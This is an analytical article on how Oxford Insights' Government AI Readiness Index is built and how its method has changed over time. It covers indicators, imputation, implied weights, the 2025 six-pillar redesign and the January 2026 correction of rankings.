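# The Government AI Readiness Index: how it is built and how its method has changed since 2020

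## What the index measures and what goes into it

The Government AI Readiness Index ranks national governments by how ready they are to use artificial intelligence (AI). Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, published the first edition in 2017. It covered members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The second edition, in 2019, covered all members of the United Nations, and there has been a new edition every year since. The 2025 edition, the eighth, covers 195 countries.

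Oxford Insights builds each edition of the index around a research question, which it calls the "exam question". Up to 2024 this was how ready a given government is to implement AI in its public services. Readiness here means the conditions that enable a government to use AI, not its actual use of AI. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) chose the broader question of how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and restructured the index around it.

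Richard Stirling, a co-founder of the firm, was a lead author of the 2019 edition and a co-author of the 2020 edition, Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli's *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (2020), which introduced the design that lasted until 2024. He was chief executive by the time Information Age's *UK near top of AI index* quoted him on the 2019 results, and he signed the foreword to Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues' *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2022) in the same role. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, also lists him as chief executive in its profile *Richard Stirling*, but the profile is undated, so it doesn't show whether he still holds the post in late 2026.

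National governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a benchmark of progress on AI, according to Iida and colleagues, writing for its publisher, Oxford Insights. Some of the governments in the ranking are also the firm's clients. Its home page, *We make technology work for the public good*, lists projects for the British Ministry of Justice, Bulgaria's Ministry of e-Government and, together with the United Nations Development Programme, the government of Kenya. The firm collects very little of the data itself, so its discretion lies mainly in choosing what to measure.

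### From eleven metrics to three pillars

The ranking is a composite index, a single score that combines many measurements, called indicators. Related indicators are grouped into dimensions, and dimensions into pillars. In the 2022 edition, for example, the number of people per thousand who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, is one of five indicators in the Human Capital dimension, which is one of three dimensions in the Technology Sector pillar. The index averages the scores at each level to produce the next, ending with a total out of 100 for each country.

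The 2019 edition, *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019), was simpler, with 11 metrics in four clusters: governance; infrastructure and data; skills and education; and government and public services. Each cluster was based on a working hypothesis. For instance, one hypothesis was that governments need legal and ethical frameworks if people are to trust public uses of AI, so the governance cluster had one metric for data protection law and another for a national AI strategy. The skills metrics included the number of AI start-ups on Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies.

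Eleven metrics are few for such a broad subject, and the report acknowledged the index's weaknesses. A UN measure of online public services was counted twice, once on its own and once as part of a broader UN e-government index, though according to the report this did not significantly change the rankings. Several datasets did not cover every country, and countries lost points for missing data.

The third edition, in 2020, kept the exam question and changed most of what lay beneath it. Its commissioner was again the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian body that funds research in developing countries. Shearer and colleagues tripled the number of indicators to 33 and replaced the four clusters with ten dimensions. They worked from three hypotheses about what makes a government ready, and each became a pillar:

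- Government: the state has to be willing to adopt AI, and able to change the way it works in order to do so.
- Technology Sector: the state needs a good supply of AI tools, which it will largely get from companies.
- Data and Infrastructure: those tools need plentiful and representative data, and the networks and computing to run them and bring them to citizens.

The 2020 edition ranked 172 countries. Global Government Forum's *USA tops AI readiness index* (2020) reported that the United States came first and that Singapore, the leader in 2019, fell to sixth. Because so much of the method changed between the two editions, the fall is poor evidence that Singapore's government had become less ready.

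### The ten dimensions

The 2022 edition is a good example of the three-pillar design because Rogerson and colleagues list all 39 indicators in a table, with a guiding question for each dimension and a source for each indicator. Twelve indicators belong to the Government pillar, fifteen to Technology Sector and twelve to Data and Infrastructure.

The Government pillar opens with Vision, whose only indicator is whether the country has a national AI strategy. The firm's researchers look this up themselves, with the help of trackers such as the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. Miller and Stirling argued in 2019 that a comprehensive strategy shows a concerted effort to gain from AI and to deal with the problems it brings. But it is a rather weak signal, because a government can publish a strategy without funding it or acting on it. By 2022, 70% of high-income countries had published one.

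Governance and Ethics measures whether a country has the regulation and ethical frameworks to introduce AI in a way that builds trust. One of its five indicators is data protection law, taken from a UN record of legislation worldwide. This law matters more for public services than for optional commercial products because public services handle a great deal of personal data that citizens cannot easily refuse to provide.

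Digital Capacity measures what the state can already do with information technology. Its indicators include the quality of online services, from the UN e-Government Survey, and foundational IT systems, from the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index. A ministry that still runs on paper has no digital systems to connect an AI system to, and probably has few staff who could evaluate one before buying it.

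The last dimension of this pillar, Adaptability, covers a government's ability to change and innovate. One indicator, government effectiveness, comes from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and records perceptions of the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking, and of the civil service's independence from political pressure. Another is the publication of procurement data, from the Global Data Barometer. None of this is specific to AI, but the reasoning is that an effective administration will be better at delivering any kind of change, including the adoption of AI.

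In the Technology Sector pillar, maturity concerns whether a country's technology companies can supply the government. Rogerson and colleagues explain that a mature sector has later-stage companies with finished products that a government can buy off the shelf. The indicators include the number of AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion), from the market research firm CB Insights, and trade in information technology goods and services, from the UN's trade and development body.

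Innovation Capacity covers the conditions for newer companies and ideas. Its indicators include research and development spending, with data from UNESCO, and the number of AI research papers, with data from the publication database Scimago. Start-ups matter to a public buyer because they build new applications and can compete on price for government contracts.

Human Capital measures the skills available to the sector. Its indicators include GitHub users, as a proxy for programming ability, and the percentage of science and technology graduates who are women, from World Bank data. The Government AI Readiness Index 2022 added the graduate indicator, arguing that a more diverse group of developers is more likely to build tools that suit the whole population. Many countries with high scores elsewhere in the index did badly on this indicator, and Western Europe and the Pacific had the lowest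 regional averages.

A country's standing can differ from one pillar to another. In 2022 the United States had the highest technology sector score, 81.67, and Singapore was second with 68.50. Singapore led the other two pillars, but the United States came first overall by less than two points.

The third pillar includes infrastructure, the physical and commercial equipment that AI tools need. The firm counts the data centre regions that the five largest cloud providers operate in a country, and uses a map by the testing company Ookla to assess the state of 5G mobile networks. Without such equipment, a government may own a useful model but have no practical way to run it or reach people with it.

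Data Availability concerns the data available for training AI models. Two of its five indicators are the share of households with internet access, from the International Telecommunication Union, and statistical capacity, from the World Bank. Connected households produce digital records, and a good statistical office collects and maintains other data.

Data Representativeness concerns whom the data describe. Its only two indicators are the gap between men and women in internet access, from the Economist Intelligence Unit's Inclusive Internet Index, and the cost of the cheapest internet-enabled device relative to GDP per head, from the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. People who are seldom online leave fewer records, and a system trained on other people's records may serve them badly. Both indicators are very indirect, since they measure who can get online rather than the make-up of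 any dataset a government holds.

### Where the data come from

The 39 indicators in the 2022 index fall into five types by source. The types overlap a little, because bodies such as the World Bank publish both plain statistics and their own indices.

| Kind of source | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Other organisations' indices and scores | 18 | Online services (UN e-Government Survey); government effectiveness (World Bank) |
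| International statistics and legal records | 9 | Households with internet access (International Telecommunication Union); research spending (UNESCO) |
| Counts from companies and private databases | 6 | AI unicorns (CB Insights); GitHub users (GitHub) |
| Survey of business leaders | 4 | Digital skills; government's responsiveness to change (both from the Global Competitiveness Index) |
| The firm's own desk research | 2 | National AI strategy; national ethics framework |

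Almost half of the inputs are scores already compiled by others, who made their own choices about what to count. The four survey indicators come from the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, which Rogerson and colleagues say is based on the Forum's Executive Opinion Survey of business leaders. These indicators record how executives see a country's skills and regulation. By 2022 the data were three years old, but the authors kept them for lack of a suitable alternative.

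Desk research supplies only two indicators, but both are directly about AI and depend on what the researchers can find. In August 2026 Oxford Insights began inviting governments to submit evidence.

Only four of the 39 indicators concern AI specifically: the national strategy, the ethics framework, the number of AI unicorns and the number of AI papers. Three more, all from the Network Readiness Index, cover "emerging technologies" generally. The other 32 measure things like broadband, venture capital, graduates and the quality of the civil service, and most of them would fit unchanged in a ranking of countries by general digital development.

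Only four of the 39 indicators in the 2022 edition are specific to AI, for two reasons. The Government AI Readiness Index treats AI in public services as dependent on broad foundations, which is plausible. It also aims to rank as many countries as possible, 181 in that edition, so it uses indicators for which most countries have data, and measurements specific to AI seldom cover that many. As a result, a country can do well with little AI policy. New Zealand came 28th in 2022 while its national AI strategy was still in preparation. However, the count of four understates AI's part in the total score, because the averaging gives Vision's only indicator much more influence than one indicator in 39 would suggest.

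### Readiness and implementation

The index measures the capabilities and enabling factors that a government needs before it can implement AI, not implementation itself. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* relays this as the report's explanation for China's rank of 19th in 2020, which surprised readers who knew how widely Chinese authorities already used AI. A government may run AI systems on a large scale and still score modestly if some of those enabling factors are weak.

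The 2019 edition ranked China 20th. Miller and Stirling thought this was too low because China already used AI in many public programmes, and they would have expected it at or near the top. They attributed the result at least partly to missing data, since the open data index they relied on did not include China. The 2020 edition instead treated actual use as outside the ranking's scope, which is more consistent for an index of readiness. It also means that a high rank is not evidence that a government uses AI much, or well.

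The 2020 explanation is easier to check against the 2022 scores. China ranked 17th, with the tenth-best technology sector in the world but the lowest Data and Infrastructure score of any country in the top 30. Rogerson and colleagues attribute that low score to household internet access and the cost of devices relative to income, which they read as signs of a digital divide. In their view, the divide affects readiness because the data may not represent the whole population and some people entitled to a digital service cannot reach it.

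The index has never fully separated readiness for AI from its use. One of the 2022 infrastructure indicators is the adoption of emerging technologies, and the 2025 edition devotes one of its six pillars to adoption in the public sector. In that edition China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues consider even 8th place too low, this time because researchers outside the country can see only part of what its government does with AI.

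## How raw data become a country's score

In the three-pillar editions, the last step in calculating a country's score is a plain average. Most of the choices that affect its rank come earlier, when Oxford Insights decides which countries have enough data, fills the gaps and puts percentages, dollars and counts of companies on one scale. The 2022 edition (Rogerson and colleagues) and *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) describe these steps in nearly the same words, and the 2024 edition kept most of the steps.

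### Inclusion and missing values

A country is ranked only if it has values for more than half of the indicators, which means at least 20 when there are 39. In 2022, 13 countries fell short, among them North Korea, Somalia, Monaco and several small island states. A year later, eleven of them passed the threshold, and only Micronesia and Palau were still excluded. Five of the eleven were excluded again in 2024, when there were 40 indicators, according to the list of exclusions in *Data Critique*, a project page at the University of California, Los Angeles. The number of ranked countries rose from 181 in 2022 to 193 in 2023, then fell to 188 in 2024, so a small change in rank near the bottom of the table may only reflect which other countries were ranked.

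A country that passes can still lack as many as 19 values. For most indicators, the firm fills each gap with the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group. A few indicators allow only scores of 0, 50 or 100, so the firm rounds the average to the nearest of these.

This peer-group imputation assumes that neighbours with similar incomes resemble each other. The assumption is fairly safe for mobile phone subscriptions but less so for anything that depends on a government's own decisions. The method also works badly when the group is tiny. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, counts as a high-income country, and the only other high-income countries in the index's Pacific region in 2023 were Australia and New Zealand. More than 40% of Nauru's values were missing, and their replacements would have come largely from those two countries. Nauru ranked 79th that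 year, ahead of Rwanda, Morocco and Kenya. In 2024 it had too little data to be ranked.

The firm leaves a missing value blank when a country has no usable peers, either because it is alone in its group or because the whole group lacks the data. This applied to five countries in 2022 and eleven in 2023, including the United States and Canada. Those two are the only members of the North American region, so when both lack a value, there is no peer value to use for either.

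It is less clear how an unfilled gap affects the score. Hankins and colleagues say the scores of these eleven countries are based on fewer data points, which suggests that the average leaves out missing values. But they also attribute North Korea's total of 9.20 partly to a lack of data. In both 2022 (Yemen, Syria and Afghanistan) and 2023 (Yemen, Syria and North Korea), the three lowest Data and Infrastructure scores belonged to countries without usable peers, and all three were at least ten points below the fourth-lowest score. War and isolation explain some of this, though South Sudan and Somalia scored much higher. Missing data may count as zero at some stage of the calculation, which would penalise the countries about which least is known.

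### Putting everything on one scale

Normalisation converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the ends of the scale. Government effectiveness, for instance, runs from −2.5 to 2.5. A country with a value of 1.5 is 4 points above the bottom of a scale 5 points long, so it scores 80.

For nearly all other indicators in 2022 and 2023, the minimum was 0. The maximum was the highest possible value if the data came from another index, and otherwise the highest value any country had reached. In the second case, if the leading country improves, other countries' scores fall even if their own data have not changed.

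The firm capped two indicators. A country earns the full 100 points for mobile subscriptions at 130 per 100 people, because more than that would bring no real improvement. It earns full marks for the share of women among science and technology graduates at 50%, since the aim is parity. In 2023 the firm also reversed two indicators on which a low value is good, the gender gap in internet access and the time that managers spend on government regulations. It subtracted the value from 100, so a country whose managers spend 8% of their time on regulations scores 92 on that indicator.

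In 2024, the minimum of the scale became the lowest value observed, according to Abdel Qader (2025), a researcher at the Egyptian Cabinet's information centre, in the critical review *رؤية نقدية لمؤشر جاهزية الحكومة للذكاء الاصطناعى لعام 2024م*. If the weakest country on an outside index has 40 points out of 100, it would have kept those 40 points under the earlier rule but gets 0 under the new one. A country's scores for 2023 and 2024 are therefore not strictly comparable, even on an indicator that stayed the same.

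Counts of companies and similar data need another step before normalisation because a few countries have huge values and many have almost none. The firm identifies such indicators by their skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and their kurtosis, which measures how heavily extreme values weigh in it. An indicator counts as skewed if its absolute skewness is above 2.0 and its kurtosis is above 3.5, or if its kurtosis is above 10 regardless of skewness.

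Nine indicators met this test in both 2022 and 2023. The firm did not transform those that were already processed scores, such as the availability of venture capital. It transformed the rest, seven in 2022 and eight in 2023. The eight were AI unicorns, other technology unicorns, trade in information technology goods, trade in information technology services, research spending, AI papers, GitHub users and supercomputers. Abdel Qader lists the same eight for 2024.

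The transformation replaces each value x with log(1 + x). Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, and keeps a value of zero at zero. If the highest count were 600 unicorns, for example, a country with 10 would score about 2 out of 100 without the logarithm (10/600) and about 37 with it (log(11)/log(601)).

The logarithm gives points for proportional growth, so in the same example the first unicorn is worth about 11 points, as much as going from 300 to 600. This makes sense if the question is whether a government can find any capable supplier at home, because the first few companies matter more than the five-hundredth. But it also makes a dominant technology sector look less dominant than it is. The logarithm does little to reduce skew when many countries have no unicorns or supercomputers. In those cases the firm accepted some remaining skew after checking that the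 countries above zero were reasonably spread out.

### Averaging and implied weights

The firm then averages the scores level by level. In 2022, the United States had a total score of 85.72, the average of its pillar scores of 86.21, 81.67 and 89.28.

In a plain average, a high score in one area can fully offset a low score in another. Malaysia and Switzerland ranked 23rd and 24th in 2023, with totals of 68.71 and 68.57. But Malaysia was almost 23 points ahead in the Government pillar, while Switzerland was ahead in the other two. The total doesn't show that the two governments would face quite different problems in adopting AI.

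Rogerson and colleagues write that all indicators, dimensions and pillars have equal weight. This is true within each group, but the groups differ in size, so the indicators do not have equal shares of the total. The national AI strategy is the only indicator in Vision, one of four dimensions in one of three pillars. Its implied weight is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3% of the total score. The number of AI research papers is one of five indicators in one of three dimensions, so its weight is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 2.2%. The same arithmetic gives the weights of all 39 indicators in 2022 and 2023:

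| Dimension | Number of indicators | Implied weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1 | 8.3% |
| Data Representativeness | 2 | 5.6% |
| Digital Capacity, Adaptability | 3 in each | 2.8% |
| Maturity, Innovation Capacity, Human Capital, Infrastructure, Data Availability | 5 in each | 2.2% |
| Governance and Ethics | 5 | 1.7% |

If all indicators had equal weight, each would count for 2.6% of the total score. The AI strategy indicator counts for more than three times that, and for five times as much as the indicator on data protection law. The two Data Representativeness indicators together count as much as all the Infrastructure indicators combined. The four indicators specific to AI make up 14.4% of the total, and more than half of that comes from the strategy indicator.

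The strategy indicator's 8.3% weight understates its influence on the ranking, because an indicator's influence also depends on how widely countries' scores vary. Publishing a strategy can immediately raise a country's score on this indicator from 0 to 100, which adds 8.3 points to its total, while raising its score for AI research papers from 40 to 50 adds 0.2 points.

### The effect of publishing a strategy

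Senegal published its AI strategy in 2023. Its total score rose from 34.51 to 42.58 that year, and its rank from 116th to 91st. Its Government pillar score rose by 24.64 points, while the other two pillar scores hardly moved. A full score for Vision is worth 25 points in the Government pillar, so the strategy very probably accounts for the rise.

This is an inference, because the score tables in the two reports give only totals and pillars. Evidence from other countries makes it much stronger. Abdel Qader explains that in 2024 the firm gave 100 points for a published strategy, 50 for a draft or clear evidence that one was on the way, and 0 otherwise. Rogerson's and Hankins's teams describe the indicator as a yes-or-no question, but the changes between their two editions fit the three-step scale. On that scale, a score of 50 adds 12.5 points to the Government pillar.

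| Country | Strategy | Government pillar, 2022 | Government pillar, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Published in 2023 | 35.01 | 59.65 | +24.64 |
| Rwanda | Published in 2023 | 53.28 | 67.82 | +14.54 |
| Benin | Published in 2023 | 48.40 | 61.38 | +12.98 |
| Tajikistan | Announced in 2022, published in 2023 | 41.81 | 53.18 | +11.37 |
| Ethiopia | Forthcoming in 2023 | 25.15 | 37.29 | +12.14 |
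| Sri Lanka | Forthcoming in 2023 | 30.19 | 42.05 | +11.86 |
| Uzbekistan | Announced in 2022, still forthcoming in 2023 | 49.90 | 49.07 | −0.83 |
| Azerbaijan | Announced in 2022, still forthcoming in 2023 | 56.85 | 55.86 | −0.99 |

Tajikistan seems to have gone from half marks to full marks, and Ethiopia and Sri Lanka from zero to half marks. Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan, whose strategies made no visible progress, stayed the same. The matches are not exact because other indicators in the pillar also changed.

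The effect on rank can be large in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. Without the 8.3 points, Senegal would have scored about 34.25 in 2023 and ranked 128th instead of 91st. New Zealand may have lost points for lacking a strategy. Its strategy was in preparation in 2022, but in 2023 Hankins and colleagues wrote that the country still lacked one. Its Government pillar score fell by 11.38 points, close to half the points a strategy is worth. A loss of that size would explain about half of the drop in its total score. Its rank fell from 28th to 49th.

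New Zealand's Government pillar score was then 51.85, almost 8 points below Senegal's. If New Zealand had 0 for Vision and Senegal had 100, their averages on the other three dimensions were about 69 and 46. Senegal's strategy alone would then have outweighed New Zealand's clear lead in regulation, digital services and administrative capacity. It is hard to argue that having a strategy is such a strong sign of readiness.

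### Old data, imputed data and untested choices

In 2023 the firm replaced three of the four indicators from the World Economic Forum's 2019 Global Competitiveness Index. It kept the fourth, government's responsiveness to change, because it found no suitable alternative. This indicator has an implied weight of 2.8%, and its data predate both the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Two other indicators, statistical capacity and women's share of science and technology graduates, also used data from 2019.

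Another problem is that nine indicators mix data from different years. Where a country had no recent figure for research spending or trade, for example, the firm used the latest one available, which was sometimes five or more years old. Hankins and colleagues thought an old value was better than none, which is probably right for quantities that change slowly. But countries next to each other in the ranking may be scored on data from different years, and the published scores don't show which countries this affects.

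In 2023 the firm listed 26 countries with more than 40% of their values imputed, including all eleven that had just passed the inclusion threshold. Most were small or very poor, but the list also included Taiwan, which ranked 19th with a score of 70.25. Taiwan is absent from many international datasets. At least 16 of its 39 values must have been averages for its peer group, the high-income countries of East Asia, three of which were in the global top ten.

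The peer averages may describe Taiwan quite well, since it resembles Japan and South Korea in many ways. But if the imputed values were on average ten points too high, and carried average weight, Taiwan's total would be about 4 points too high and it should have ranked about 29th. If they were ten points too low, it should have ranked 11th.

Abdel Qader objects that the imputation makes the index less accurate for the countries concerned. The firm imputes data so that the index can cover more countries, and it published the list of heavily imputed scores for transparency. That is a fair defence of including these countries, though a note beside each score would serve readers better than a list in an annex. *Data Critique* raises the concern that countries with incomplete data end up marginalised. Excluding countries does marginalise them, but the scores of those that stay in can be too high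 or too low, and Nauru's was almost certainly too high.

Abdel Qader's other objections vary in strength. She considers unicorns and supercomputers poor indicators because data are available for few countries. Most countries that score zero on these indicators have none, so the zeros are real measurements, but little can be learned about countries from an indicator on which so many tie at zero. She also warns that executives answering the World Economic Forum's surveys may favour certain governments, which is plausible and hard to check from outside. Her criticism that equal weights ignore how important each indicator is becomes stronger once the implied weights are known. The strategy's large share is a by-product of putting it in its own dimension, and neither Rogerson's team nor Hankins's explains why it should count for so much.

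Neither team publishes a margin of error or a test of how the ranking would change under other reasonable choices. This matters because many totals are very close. In 2023, 2.2 points separated France in 6th place from Australia in 12th. Germany was 0.18 points ahead of Japan, and a ten-point change on a single indicator with a weight of 2.2% could have reversed their order.

Such tests are feasible for an index of this kind. The University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government has published a set of them for its *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, which compares national civil services. The school recalculated its index with stricter rules for including countries, with different weights, and with only the 23 metrics that cover nearly every country. It also tried three ways of filling gaps in the data, including the average by region and income group that Oxford Insights uses.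 Both indexes use simple averages, so Oxford Insights could run similar tests without redesigning its own.

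## How the index changed from 2021 to the 2025 redesign

Oxford Insights has changed the index in every edition since 2020. Until 2024 it kept the three pillars and changed the indicators within them. In 2025 it replaced the pillars as well.

| Edition | Countries | Indicators | Dimensions | Pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 172 | 33 | 10 | 3 |
| 2021 | 160 | 42 | 10 | 3 |
| 2022 | 181 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
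| 2023 | 193 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
| 2024 | 188 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 2025 | 195 | 69 | 14 | 6 |

In late October 2026, the 2025 edition was the latest on the Oxford Insights home page. The 2023 and 2025 editions both came out in December, so a 2026 edition may follow soon.

### Changes within the three pillars

The 2021 edition added nine indicators to the previous year's 33. In 2022, Rogerson and colleagues renamed the Technology Sector's Size dimension to Maturity. The new name suits the dimension because it measures whether companies can sell finished products to a government, which a large sector of young start-ups might not be able to do.

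The 2022 edition also added indicators on data governance to the Data Availability dimension, which lowered that dimension's average score by 10 points. Data Availability made up a ninth of the total score, so the average total fell by about 1.1 points from this change alone, even if nothing had changed in the countries.

In 2023, Hankins and colleagues replaced most of the outdated survey indicators and also switched from counting cloud providers' data centre regions to counting supercomputers. Both counts concern computing power, but a government can rent capacity from a commercial cloud region, while supercomputers often belong to research institutes and serve their projects. The supercomputer indicator had an implied weight of 2.2%, so a country with plenty of cloud services but no supercomputer could lose up to 2.2 points, enough to move it down several places near the top of the table.

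The 2024 edition added one indicator and still used plain averages at every level, as *Data Critique* describes. The new minimum of each scale lowered many scores, but some governments gained points by publishing AI strategies. The Tashkent Times lists Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia among the countries that formalised their AI plans that year. Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan had probably received half marks for forthcoming strategies in 2023, so full marks would have added about 4.2 points to their totals.

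### The new question and the six pillars

Iida and colleagues give three reasons for changing the exam question to how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public.

- Public services are only one way in which AI can benefit people. A government can also promote its use in schools, hospitals and businesses, or develop AI systems itself.
- The benefits are not inevitable. As AI becomes more capable and more widely used, the possible harms grow, and a question about implementing AI in public services leaves out the government's job of limiting them.
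- Governments use the index as a source of advice on how to respond to AI in general, so a broader framework suits them better.

The second reason is the most convincing, because the old index gave little credit for preparing for harms outside the public sector. The third is a good reason to widen the advice in the report, but it does not affect whether the new scores are more accurate.

The redesign is based on a theory of change, an account of the steps by which government action is supposed to lead to public benefit. A government first needs the policy capacity to decide what role it wants to play. Its two main levers are then secure AI infrastructure and rules to protect the public interest. It can use these to support the use of AI in the public sector and the development and spread of AI in the wider economy. Finally, society has to be resilient enough to cope with the resulting changes.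 Each of these elements became a pillar.

| Pillar | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | Policy vision; policy commitment |
| Governance | Governance principles; regulatory compliance |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing capacity; enabling technical infrastructure; data quality |
| Public Sector Adoption | Digital policy; e-government delivery |
| Development and Diffusion | Human capital; AI sector maturity; AI technology diffusion |
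| Resilience | Societal transition; safety and security |

This design keeps much of the old index. Development and Diffusion covers roughly what the Technology Sector pillar did, and AI Infrastructure replaces Data and Infrastructure. The old Government pillar has split into Policy Capacity, Governance and Public Sector Adoption. Resilience is the most novel part.

Iida and colleagues describe the framework as normative, meaning it sets out what governments should think about. They try to stay neutral about the means. For example, the index is meant to recognise both governments that regulate AI by law and those that pursue similar goals through voluntary programmes.

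### Data and weights in 2025

The 2022 and 2023 reports ended with a methodology annex. The 2025 report, by Iida and colleagues, has none and refers readers to a dataset on the firm's website. It does not list the 69 indicators with their sources, explain how the firm handles missing data, or state any weights.

All but three of the 195 published Policy Capacity scores are multiples of half a point. Survey results and economic statistics are unlikely to produce such round numbers, so the firm's researchers probably score this pillar by filling in a checklist for each country. The exceptions are Micronesia, Sweden and Taiwan, whose scores may include estimates for missing values.

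More desk research would also help explain how the index could cover 195 countries, including Micronesia and Palau, which had too little data even in 2023. Researchers can look for a policy document in any country, but if they find nothing, they may not know whether the document doesn't exist or is just hard to find. Bolivia, Niger and Nauru all score 0 for Policy Capacity.

The weights can be worked out from the results. Denmark has a higher average score across the six pillars than Germany but ranks 11th, while Germany ranks 6th, so the pillars are not weighted equally. One set of weights reproduces ten of the total scores that Iida and colleagues print, each to within 0.01 points, and also puts the top 20 countries in the right order.

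| Pillar | Weight | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 84.50 |
| Governance | 15% | 94.02 | 91.17 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 59.51 | 73.28 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 85.26 | 82.89 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 58.91 | 66.24 |
| Resilience | 10% | 90.01 | 73.37 |
| **Plain average** | | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Denmark scores higher than Germany in four pillars, but Germany scores higher in the two with the largest weights. If all pillars had equal weights, Denmark would rank 5th and Germany 9th, just behind Norway, whose unweighted average is 79.1.

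The six weights fit the ten totals so closely that they are almost certainly right, but the reasons for them are unclear. The two heaviest pillars have three dimensions each and the others have two, but counting every dimension equally would give those two pillars about 21% each and the others about 14% each. The actual weights are round numbers, so the firm presumably chose them deliberately, and its report should have explained why. The index's central question is about what a government can do, yet half of the score depends on a country's computing, data, companies and skills, which governments only partly control.

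The redesign seems to have fixed one problem, which was that a national AI strategy counted for too much. In the old index, a strategy alone was worth 8.3 points out of 100. Now the whole of Policy Capacity is worth 10, and a strategy is only part of it.

### The correction of January 2026

Oxford Insights released the 2025 edition on 22 December and replaced it in January. Iida and colleagues state in a footnote to the new ranking table that the December version contained "incorrect scores and rankings" and that the new data are validated. They do not give the cause of the errors. The 2023 report also had a second version, two weeks after the first, but Hankins and colleagues describe its corrections as minor.

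The changes in January were larger. Some of the withdrawn figures still appear in news reports from December, including *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* and a summary by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais.

| Country | Rank in December | Rank in January |
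|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 |
| France | 3 | 2 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 | 19 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 |
| Lebanon | 113 | 117 |

The weights above also reproduce the December totals of the Philippines (57.76) and Lebanon (34.38), so the correction must have changed the pillar scores, not the weights. For the Philippines, Lebanon and South Korea, the scores for Policy Capacity and Public Sector Adoption are the same in both versions, but those for AI Infrastructure, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience all differ.

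Most of these differences are small. They may come from an error in the highest value of an indicator, which would shift every other country's score if the firm still scales the data as it did before. The Philippines' Governance score, however, rose by exactly 12.50 points, from 70.84 to 83.34, which looks more like the result of rescoring a single item. That increase accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the country's total, from 57.76 to about 60.5.

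Scores generally went up. North America's average rose by 1.76 points and Western Europe's by 1.67, but Eastern Europe's by only 0.55. China's total also rose, to about 76.3, but South Korea and Singapore overtook it. In the corrected ranking, less than one point separates the Netherlands in 4th place from China in 8th, so small errors were enough to change the order.

The December figures had already been reported in the news by then. Asia Business Daily described South Korea's fall from 3rd place in 2024 to 8th as a sign that the country was lagging in computing infrastructure and in the use of AI in government. In the corrected data, South Korea ranks 5th overall and 13th, rather than 17th, for AI Infrastructure. Iida and colleagues still write in the corrected report that the Philippines rose seven places, which seems to be left over from the December version, which ranked it 49th. Its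 corrected rank of 43rd is a rise of 13 places.

### Comparing one year with another

The 2020 and 2021 reports warned readers against comparing results from different years. Iida and colleagues make such comparisons, although their method changed much more than it had in 2021. They describe China's rise from 23rd to 8th and Spain's from 31st to 13th as progress.

Governments did the same with the December results. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation presents the country's rise to 40th place alongside that year's achievements, such as an AI assistant for public services, without mentioning that the method had changed. Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted a climb from 76th to 60th, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. The correction moved Ukraine to 41st and Kazakhstan to 58th.

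Egypt's case shows that a change of rank can mean little. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that the country rose 14 places, from 65th to 51st. Its score rose from 55.6 to 57.5, but the two scores come from different sets of indicators with different weights, so even this small gain has no clear meaning. In January, Egypt's score rose again, to about 59.1, but its rank fell to 52nd.

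China's rise is the most prominent example, and part of it comes from the weights. China ranks second in the world in AI Infrastructure and in Development and Diffusion, the two pillars with the largest weights. With equal weights, it would rank 12th overall instead of 8th.

A change in what the index counts probably accounts for much of the remaining difference between 23rd and 12th. China's weak point in 2022 was Data and Infrastructure, because of household internet access and the cost of devices. The new AI Infrastructure pillar puts more emphasis on computing capacity, in which China is strong, so infrastructure became one of its best results without the country having to change.

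Some of the rise probably reflects real change too. Iida and colleagues point to competitive models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, domestic AI chips from Huawei, and AI research output in 2024 equal to that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. But most of these achievements built up over several years, so they cannot easily explain a jump of 15 places in one year.

China's score of 49.02 for Public Sector Adoption also calls for caution. It is lower than the scores of more than 90 countries, including Uganda and Bangladesh. The limited view from outside the country probably affects this pillar most. The score is probably too low, and China's rank depends heavily on it. With Germany's score of 82.89, China would have a total of about 81.3 and rank 2nd.

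Jamaica's case makes it easier to separate real change from the effect of the new method. It rose from 122nd to 99th and made a real change in that time by publishing its first AI strategy. Its Policy Capacity score is 50, while nearby Trinidad and Tobago, which has not published a strategy, scores 23. If Jamaica had also scored 23, it would have ranked about 107th. By this rough estimate, the strategy accounts for about eight of the 23 places Jamaica gained. The other 15 could come from further progress, the new method or both.

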